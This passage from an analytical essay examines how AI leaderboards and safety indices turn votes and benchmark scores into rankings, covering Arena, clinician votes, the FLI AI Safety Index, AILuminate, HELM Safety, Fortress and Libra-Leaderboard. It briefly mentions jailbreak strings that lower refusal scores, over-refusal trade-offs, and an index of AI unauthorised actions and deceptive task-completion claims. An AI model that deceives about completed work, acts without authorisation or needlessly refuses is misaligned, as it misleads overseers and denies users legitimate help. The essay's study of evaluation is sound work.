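Now suppose that A–B and B–C have 1,000 votes each but C–A has only 100. A has won 640 of its 1,100 votes, B 1,000 of 2,000 and C 460 of 1,100. The best fit makes each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. With B's strength at 0, A's at x and C's at −x, A's equation is

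1,000/(1 + e^(−x)) + 100/(1 + e^(−2x)) = 640,

which gives x = 0.303. A is therefore 0.607 above C, or about 105 Elo points, although C beats A.

| Result | Actual (%) | Predicted with equal votes (%) | Predicted with few C–A votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| B beats C | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| C beats A | 60 | 50 | 35 |

Arena's fit corrects for uneven sampling. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often the site samples that pair. Each C–A vote would then count ten times as much as an A–B vote, which would remove the 105-point gap and make the three ratings equal again. Readers still couldn't detect the cycle from the ratings, because three interchangeable models would also tie.

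Arena's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the pairs is true only relative to a particular set of models. When every pair counts equally, as Haghtalab and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, so a third model can change the order of two others. Suppose a near-copy of C joins the cycle. It beats A 60% of the time, loses to B 60% of the time and splits its votes evenly with C. B now usually beats two opponents, while A usually loses to two. The new fit puts B about 35 points above A, although A still wins 60% of their votes.

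### Voters with opposed tastes

Pairwise results can hide a deep split among voters even when they contain no cycle. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten equal groups with varied rankings. In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. Bradley–Terry uses only those pairwise results, so it ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

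In the second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so a user who tries only the top three models will find theirs. In the first population, 40% of users like those three models least. The order also depends on who votes, since swapping the sizes of the two groups would reverse the whole ranking.

When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fit predicts that a beats b 53% of the time and f 66% of the time. The actual rate is 60% for both. An operator who compared the predicted and actual rates would see that something was wrong, but couldn't tell which of the two populations had voted.

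Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. The top k models are stable if no model outside them is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit for three places, so the top three fail. Moving f into third place fixes this. The condition is fairly weak because the limit is 100% for one place and 50% for two, so the preference of that 40% need not affect the ranking until third place.

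Meeting the condition requires several votes from the same user, because single votes from different users aren't enough to distinguish the two populations. The proposed algorithm chooses which pairs to show each user and selects the models in rounds.

1. It samples users and builds a lottery over small groups of models, designed so that few users on average would prefer any one outside model to the whole group drawn.
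2. From the groups in the lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest sampled users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite in the chosen group is at least as good as their favourite in a randomly drawn group about a quarter of the time or more.
3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, filling about half as many places each time.

To get a ranking, the algorithm selects sets of models of increasing size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and lists the models in that order, skipping repeats. A simpler variant adds one model per round.

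The proof guarantees much less than the condition requires. It allows about 16/k of users, instead of 1/k, to prefer an outside model to a selected set, and about 64/k for a ranking built from sets that double in size. Since 64/k is at least 100% for any k up to 64, the ranking guarantee rules nothing out at the top of an ordinary leaderboard, so the practical case depends on the experiments.

In their main experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues used LMArena votes to simulate a population of users ranking the top 20 models. They treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users whose rankings varied around that category's Bradley–Terry ranking. When this variation was low, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it was unstable only for the top five, and with high variation it was stable throughout. Both new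 methods were stable in every case.

The published rankings suggest why. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two categories that made up 30% of the simulated users, above the limits of 25% for four places and 20% for five, but Bradley–Terry put it sixth. Those users were still represented, though, since the final release of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces its open-source ranking code, also includes a Bradley–Terry ranking that was fitted to the same set of votes and puts the preview second. This particular failure therefore comes from the simulated population and would not occur in the ranking fitted to the real votes.

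The new methods would also require more from voters. In one run, the method with the guarantee needed 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. Users of the simpler variant made a median of 5 comparisons, but it needed 74,150 of them.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Checking every subset would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the rating gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirmed every reversal they report, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

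| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74 |

On Chatbot Arena, removing three votes was enough to change the top five, and removing two moved one preview version of GPT-4 above another. The model that moved up had lost both of those votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and a StripedHyena model in 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit. A loss to an opponent that a model is expected to beat 90% of the time pulls its rating down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal.

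These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly means that the top two models were nearly tied, so a shared first place would have been more accurate. The basketball data support this reading, because first place was also easy to change there even though nobody doubts who won the games. Huang and colleagues credit MT-bench's stability to its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also has only six models, and wider gaps between them could explain much of the difference.

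Rigged votes are a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred of them to about 1.7 million votes significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### Private tests and selective release

Developers can also influence a rating by choosing which model to publish. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the arena. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. In a three-month period shortly before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 such versions on the site and Google had 10.

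Choosing the highest of several scores favours a lucky one. With 1,000 votes per version and a standard error of 11 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain for versions that differed in quality, but reported it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's operators replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

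Arena's estimate is close to what chance alone would produce. Even so, 11 points can matter, because the fourth- to ninth-place models in the sample ranking LMArena published with its code were all within about 12 points of one another.

Singh and colleagues also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so Arena is right that the gap was within the expected noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually explain.

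New votes remove the benefit of luck, but not the benefit of choosing the version that arena voters like best. Arena considers this selection good because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if voters prefer what the developer's customers need. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know about safety, since the developer may have chosen a version because voters found it likeable.

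Arena and its critics also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that any developer may test several versions. It also said the gain may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge.

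### Arena's method in 2026

Arena's policy of April 2026 still lets developers test several unreleased versions anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model. If a developer then releases a tested model, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time, but the policy includes neither.

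LMArena still computes its ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit, but it has added reweighting for models with fewer votes and a faster formula for confidence intervals. For its style-controlled leaderboards, it estimates how much a response's style affects votes and removes that effect from the model's rating. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter introduced in September 2025 removes voters with statistically abnormal patterns.

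In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit to correct for each bias. Corrections like these make the ratings a better record of what voters prefer, but each model still gets one number, so the ratings can't represent cyclic preferences or differences between groups of voters.

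Arena has partly moved away from votes for ranking agents. The agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026 uses signs such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections, and Arena revised its method again on 18 November. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims that a task is complete. This index comes much closer to measuring safety than a vote between two answers does.

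### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert votes identify safer models. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries compared 13 language models' answers to medical questions, without knowing which model had written which, and cast 26,804 votes. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, and a rating of −1 or −2 counted as a clinically meaningful failure. The table lists seven of the models in order of Bradley–Terry strength.

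| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures (%) | Accuracy failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.53 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7 | 35.4 |

The clinicians' favourite model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, and Llama-3.3-70B, second from last in preference, had one of the lowest. Elhassan and colleagues print a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures on one of their plots, but the 12 models in their published table give a correlation of only −0.06 between preference strength and failure rate. By the table's figures, preference barely predicts which model is safer, which still supports their warning against using one as a proxy for the other.

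The models did not all face the same questions. Several, including GPT-4o, also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and GPT-4o failed on 53% of those cases. Its overall failure rates therefore partly reflect harder questions, and Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a safety ranking.

The individual votes avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. In about 5,160 comparisons with ratings for both answers, the clinician rated the preferred answer no more harmless than the other in 46.0% of cases, including 4.0% where it was rated less harmless. For accuracy, the figures were 39.0% and 2.1%. Most of the cases behind the larger figures, which Elhassan and colleagues stress, were ties. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer had the better rating about 93% of the time for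 harmlessness and about 97% for accuracy. This agreement may be somewhat inflated, since the same person voted and rated, and liking an answer could raise its ratings.

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more dangerous. The larger problem is that a vote only compares two answers. One wins even if both are harmful, and no level of a Bradley–Terry rating means "safe". On the ECG questions, 90% of the responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy, so clinicians were mostly choosing between two bad answers, and a model could have won every vote while giving dangerous advice.

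Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from features of the answers. Harmlessness and accuracy together gave a fit of 0.551, and length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, where higher is better. Refusals and advice to seek further care had almost no effect. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, which seems a poor label for completeness, since leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient.

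They then built a safety-adjusted ranking. They reversed each vote in which a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. In the comparisons with full ratings, the rule could have reversed at most about 6% of the votes.

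The adjustment works well when one answer is at least as good as the other on both criteria, but it fails when the criteria conflict. Suppose answer A is more harmless and answer B is more accurate. The rule changes a vote for A to a vote for B because B is more accurate, and a vote for B to a vote for A because A is more harmless. It therefore reverses the clinician's judgement whichever answer they chose, in the very cases where someone has to decide which criterion matters more.

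## Scoring rules of current safety leaderboards

The clinicians' safety-adjusted ranking was a one-off experiment, but several organisations publish safety rankings for general use. Each uses a fixed rule to turn its evidence into a ranking. The rules range from averaging experts' grades to sorting on one column.

### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades companies instead of models in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Four indicators are sets of benchmark results. Most of the others concern conduct, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or hires outside testers.

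Seven independent experts reviewed the evidence, though not all graded every domain. Within a domain, each reviewer weighed the indicators as they saw fit and gave every company a letter grade. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where C is 2.0, C+ is 2.3, B− is 2.7 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores. The last column of the table, which is not part of the index, shows the letter whose value is nearest to the company's score.

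| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
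| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | F | F |

As with the tests in aiXamine, weighting the domains equally gives individual indicators different weights. If reviewers weigh indicators evenly within a domain, each of the four existential safety indicators counts two and a half times as much as each of the ten information sharing indicators.

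A developer choosing a model would care most about current harms, the domain that contains the benchmark results. Reviewers also considered lawsuits, watermarking and military contracts in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above Meta on current harms but below it overall. Based on the published letter grades, Alibaba would overtake Meta overall if current harms counted slightly more than three times as much as each of the other domains.

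The index also tends to penalise companies that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a low grade can reflect missing data. Four of the nine companies did not return its survey, and returning it is one of the indicators.

The ranking of the companies is more robust than these choices suggest. Using the published letter grades, 31 of the 36 pairs of companies are comparable, whereas only two of the 91 pairs in the DeepSight table were. If the six domains were independent, about one pair would be comparable. Companies that do well in one domain of the index usually do well in the others, so most sets of weights would give nearly the same ranking. Some of this agreement may be a halo effect, since reviewers knew which company they were grading and could grade it in several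 domains. The coarse letter grades also create ties, which make it easier for one company to dominate another.

### What a letter hides and what it exaggerates

The letter grades are less reliable than the order. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain. Anthropic therefore dominates OpenAI on the letter grades, although the two are incomparable on the underlying scores.

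Alibaba has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance, but it ranks one place lower. Z.ai must therefore have a higher average in at least one domain where their letters match. An F can hide the largest difference, because it covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the range of any other grade. The two companies' overall scores differ by 0.01, which is how much a company's overall score rises if one of five reviewers in a domain raises a grade from C to C+.

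Letter grades exaggerate small differences between scores near a cutoff. Suppose five reviewers grade every domain, so that each company receives 30 grades. A company with 30 grades of C+ would average 2.30 and get a C+ overall. If one of those grades were a C, the average would be 2.29 and the company would get a C. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below this cutoff, and the institute's report lists it as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

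The institute rounds scores down to the next letter. Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as defensible, since the calculation uses the same numerical values for reviewers' letters, and it would change six of the nine overall grades. Only Mistral would fail, and Anthropic would have a B−. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received "only a C+" and that three companies had failed, one each from the US, China and Europe. Both statements report the index accurately, but they depend on the institute's choice to round down.

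### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, also publishes grades, but bases them on a single count of violations. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes an official test of 12,000 hidden prompts across twelve hazards, from child sexual exploitation to unqualified medical advice. A set of AI evaluators marks each response as violating the standard or not. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons calculates the top-level grade by pooling the responses from all the hazards and comparing the share of violations with that of a reference system.

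MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that the reference combines the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below assumes that the reference violates the standard on 2% of prompts, which is an invented figure.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Under half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
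| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Over 720 |

A system with 119 violations gets a better grade than one with 121, but systems with 121 and 359 violations get the same grade. A difference of two violations is far too small for the test to detect, because a count of 120 has a 95% margin of error of about 21.

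Pooling lets one hazard offset another. Suppose two systems each have 100 violations, one entirely from financial advice without a disclaimer and the other entirely from help with weapons of mass destruction. AILuminate would grade both Very Good. It also grades each hazard separately, so readers of the detailed report would see the difference, but MLCommons lets companies advertise the top-level grade alone if they state the system, language, version and date.

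Over-refusal has no place in this rule. A system that refused every request would have no violations and would be Excellent.

A new reference can also change a system's grade even if the system's responses stay the same. If the new reference violated the standard on only 1% of prompts, a system with 110 violations would fall from Very Good to Good. A new reference can't reverse the order of two systems, because both are compared with the same reference, but it can give different grades to two systems that shared one, or the same grade to two that differed.

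Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that several frontier models received grades of Very Good or Good, and that all the models tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. The grades cover only standard use, so resistance to attack does not affect them. Companies can also keep a system out of the results. The French-language page lists grades for three systems. Three others met the requirements but are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out.

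### An average that depends on one test

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) takes the plain mean of a model's scores on five benchmarks, each put on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks were chosen to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The scores below come from the October 2025 release, as recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), an evidence sheet for its index.

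| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
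| Mean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for most of the differences between models even though the benchmarks are weighted equally, as in the results that Stewart and colleagues analysed. It accounts for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4, and without it, all six models would be within 3.5 points of one another. Gemini scores highest on two of the five benchmarks, including XSTest, which covers over-refusal, but its XSTest lead over GPT-5 adds only 0.4 points to its mean.

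HELM sends HarmBench's harmful requests to the models directly, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes, although the benchmark's designers wrapped them in 16 kinds of attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues also attacked the models by adding a string of characters to each request, the scores of nine models fell by 26% on average and the ranking changed. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second to fourth, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

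AIR-Bench, the regulation-based benchmark, supports the ranking because it puts the same six models in the same order, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). Its scores run from 0.93 to 0.40, a gap almost four times as wide as on HELM Safety. Both benchmarks mostly reward refusing harmful requests, so their matching order is mainly evidence about refusal.

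### Averages that mix different things

Average scores can also fall in a narrow range because models that do well on one part of the average do poorly on another. *SSP-Bench* generates new test prompts and compares the results with a static leaderboard, aiXamine. On aiXamine's safety alignment measure, the highest and lowest scores among 24 models were 14.1 points apart. On the new prompts, the gap was 47.7 points, from 51.7% for Llama 3.3-70B to 99.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016.

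The aiXamine measure averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two run its output through content-moderation classifiers. Models that did well on the seven refusal tests also tended to refuse the new prompts (tau = 0.670 for those tests alone). Scores on the two moderation tests had a slight negative correlation with refusal of the new prompts.

Two invented models show how the average can lose the difference.

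| | Strict model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven refusal tests | 98 | 82 |
| Average of two moderation tests | 42 | 98 |
| Average of all nine | 85.6 | 85.6 |

The strict model is 16 points better at refusing, which adds 7 × 16 = 112 points to its total. It is 56 points worse on moderation, which subtracts 2 × 56 = 112. The two models tie on the leaderboard, but a developer who tried both on new harmful requests would find the strict one much safer. The strict model resembles the Qwen 3.5 family, which refused nearly all the new harmful prompts but scored about 42% on one moderation test and only 85 to 87% on the static average.

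The reason strict models do badly on moderation is less clear. *SSP-Bench* attributes their poor results to refusals that leave the classifiers little text to flag, but classifiers would normally pass text with nothing to flag.

Cancellation only partly explains the wider spread. Many static tests are so easy that most models score near the top. *SSP-Bench* also selects prompts on which models disagree, and gives this criterion more weight than any other, so its scores were bound to spread out. The gap also depends on the judge. On 20 models, one AI judge gave safety rates from 13.5% to 99.4% and another gave rates from 75.5% to 100%, although their rankings were similar. In that comparison, Llama 3.3-70B scores 26.3% under the main judge, half its score in the main results. The change in ranking is therefore better evidence than the 47.7-point figure.

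*SSP-Bench* reports a second case of mixing, in HELM Safety. Across ten models, XSTest scores correlated negatively with safety on the new prompts (tau = −0.511). If there were no ties, the model with the better XSTest score was less safe in 34 of the 45 pairs. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe, so it penalises both excessive caution and unsafe answers. The negative tau suggests that these models' XSTest scores differ mostly because some models are more cautious than others.

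This second case did little damage to HELM's ranking because XSTest scores differ too little to offset HarmBench scores. HELM's published mean had a tau of 0.600 with safety on the new prompts, compared with 0.511 for the average of its refusal tests. The negative relation is a reason to show the two results separately, not to drop HELM's check on over-refusal.

### Two scores and one ranking

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which covers national security and public safety, reports risk and over-refusal separately. It pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular dangerous details. Three AI judges answer the questions, and the response's harm score is the share of questions that get a majority "yes". A model's risk score is its average harm score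 over all harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Lower is better for both.

Scale AI then ranks the models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in brackets, so over-refusal effectively has a weight of zero. The published scores for 26 models can be used to recalculate the ranking with other weights. The table shows the nine models with the lowest risk and DeepSeek R1, which has the highest.

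| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Rank by risk | Rank if both count equally | Rank if over-refusal counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 1 | 9 | 26 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.61 | 6.03 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 21.49 | 5.14 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
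| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.61 | 2.52 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 26 | 26 | 25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first, ninth or last, depending on how much weight over-refusal gets. It refuses a fifth of the harmless prompts, and it loses first place to o3 when a point of over-refusal counts for more than about 0.22 points of risk. Giving risk and over-refusal equal weight changes the order of only 14 of the 325 pairs of models, eight of them involving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because risk scores vary much more than over-refusal scores do.

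Giving needless refusals triple weight would suit a service whose users ask many more harmless questions than harmful ones, but only if the operator considers a needless refusal about as bad as a dangerous answer. Few operators would think so for questions about chemical weapons, so Scale AI's decision to put risk first is reasonable. Giving needless refusals zero weight is harder to defend, since the benchmark's stated purpose is to measure the trade-off between needless refusals and dangerous answers.

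Scale AI's published ranks account for sampling error. They match each model's best possible rank under the interval-overlap rule, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place in the table of 26 models. A list of more than 50 models on the same page gives only risk scores. Its top two models score 8.24 and 9.63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is tied for third.

### A rule that rewards balance

A leaderboard can also build a preference for balanced models into its formula. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, combine a safety score x and a capability score y, both between 0 and 1, by measuring how far a model is from a perfect score on both:

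1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2).

They considered the ordinary average and the root mean square as alternatives. The root mean square is calculated by squaring the two scores, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Two invented models show the difference.

| Rule | Safety 0.9, capability 0.5 | Safety 0.7, capability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Root mean square | 0.73 | 0.70 |
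| Distance from perfect | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The average gives the two models the same score, the root mean square ranks the lopsided one higher, and the distance rule ranks the balanced one higher. The distance rule also ranks the (4, 4) model from the earlier example first, which no weighted sum could do. That model scores 0.40, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 0.29 each. Because the perfect score is fixed, adding a third model can't reverse the order of two others.

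The rule still trades safety against capability, at a rate that varies from model to model. A small gain in safety counts (1 − x)/(1 − y) times as much as an equal gain in capability. For the model with 0.9 and 0.5, this ratio is 0.2, so gaining one point of capability makes up for losing five points of safety.

Li and colleagues created their leaderboard because others neglected safety, but its scoring rule can reward gains in capability more than gains in safety. In the first release, which covered 26 models from 2024 or earlier, average safety scores ran from 0.55 to 0.90, while capability scores ran from about 0.2 to almost 0.9. A model with a safety score of 0.77 and a capability score of 0.5 would gain more than twice as much from a point of capability as from a point of safety, whereas a plain average would have counted the two equally.

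The rule balances safety against capability, but the safety score itself is a simple average of 57 data sets, some of which test for over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety average, 0.90, although it scored 0.25 on protecting its hidden instructions from extraction. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on that test and 0.88 overall. A gap of 0.60 on one data set changes the average by only about 0.01.

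### Arguments for and against a single grade

Kaiyom and colleagues wanted their ranking to give readers comparable results. They cite a finding that, of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers mostly reported a small selection of their own, so buyers could not compare two companies' results. This is a strong argument for a common set of tests, but a weaker one for averaging the scores, since readers could compare models just as well if the five scores were reported separately.

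A better argument for grades is that non-specialists can use them. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons says that AILuminate's grades are something "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". A purchasing manager can act on a grade of "Very Good" without knowing what the twelve hazard categories mean.

Grades can also put companies under public pressure. François and colleagues write that where regulation is still unsettled, reputational risk is often a key motive for safety measures. A grade such as C+ fits easily in a headline, and the Future of Life Institute hopes to replace scattered company claims with a comparison that general readers can follow. There is little evidence so far that shows whether this pressure works. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 edition, but the same edition reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google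 DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to pause development.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how severe a failure is. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Scales such as 1 to 5 or A to F often show only the order of severity. The review also points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users. Similarly, a model graded Very Good by AILuminate has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, but those violations could still include the worst ones.

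Most of these objections concern the tests, and would apply equally to a table with a separate column for each hazard. The review also says that good results can create a false sense of security, and that simple numbers can satisfy companies, journalists and advocates while leaving out what matters most to the people affected. This complaint applies more directly to single grades.

Kaiyom and colleagues write that HELM Safety can't establish that a model is safe, and MLCommons says that a good result means only that testing revealed no critical weakness. A purchasing manager who sees only the grade won't see those warnings. The names of the grades can also mislead. "Good" on AILuminate means about as safe as the reference system, however safe that is, whereas reviewers for the AI Safety Index grade against absolute standards. If every company became equally reckless, AILuminate's reference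 system would become less safe, and a typical system could still be graded "Good".

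## Reporting results without a full ranking

People who defend full rankings often point out that someone has to act on the results. A hospital has to install one model, even if a partial order doesn't identify a single best one. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) calls this "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

Choosing one model doesn't require ranking them all. A hospital, for example, only needs a model that no other available model beats, and if several qualify, it can choose among them by price or speed. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) argues that such a choice can be justified even when the alternatives are incomparable. A regulator that licenses models may need even less, because it can check each one against a standard without ranking those that pass.

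A single choice also reveals little about how the chooser ranks the options. In the online discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post about artificial agents that can't rank some of their options, one critic argues that such an agent will act as if it had a complete ranking once it has picked a plan. The post's author replies that an agent offered A, B and A+, a slightly better version of A, might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so picking B doesn't show that it prefers B. Similarly, a hospital that installs one of two incomparable models hasn't declared it safer than the other.

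Some buyers can also wait. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and another could pay a small cost to put the choice off. The choices the second group did make were generally more consistent, perhaps partly because people put off the hard choices and made only the easy ones. A buyer could sensibly do the same and run a trial before deciding a close case.

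The larger difficulty is that a long list of unbeaten models does little to help a buyer choose. A hospital that accepted any model on the DeepSight front could install GLM-4.5-Air, which has the lowest mean score of all 14 models.

### Choices made one after another

Accepting any unbeaten model can also go wrong over several decisions. In Broome's puzzle, a developer who switches from B to A and then from A to C ends up with a model that B dominates. Yan (2022), in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, analyses a similar case in which the chooser knows every offer in advance.

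*There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay, proposes preventing this loss with a rule against choosing any option worse than one you have already turned down. The developer gave up B, so the rule forbids C, and the developer keeps A. The essay argues that the rule never forces anyone to act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and the chooser knows what offers will come later and plans for them.

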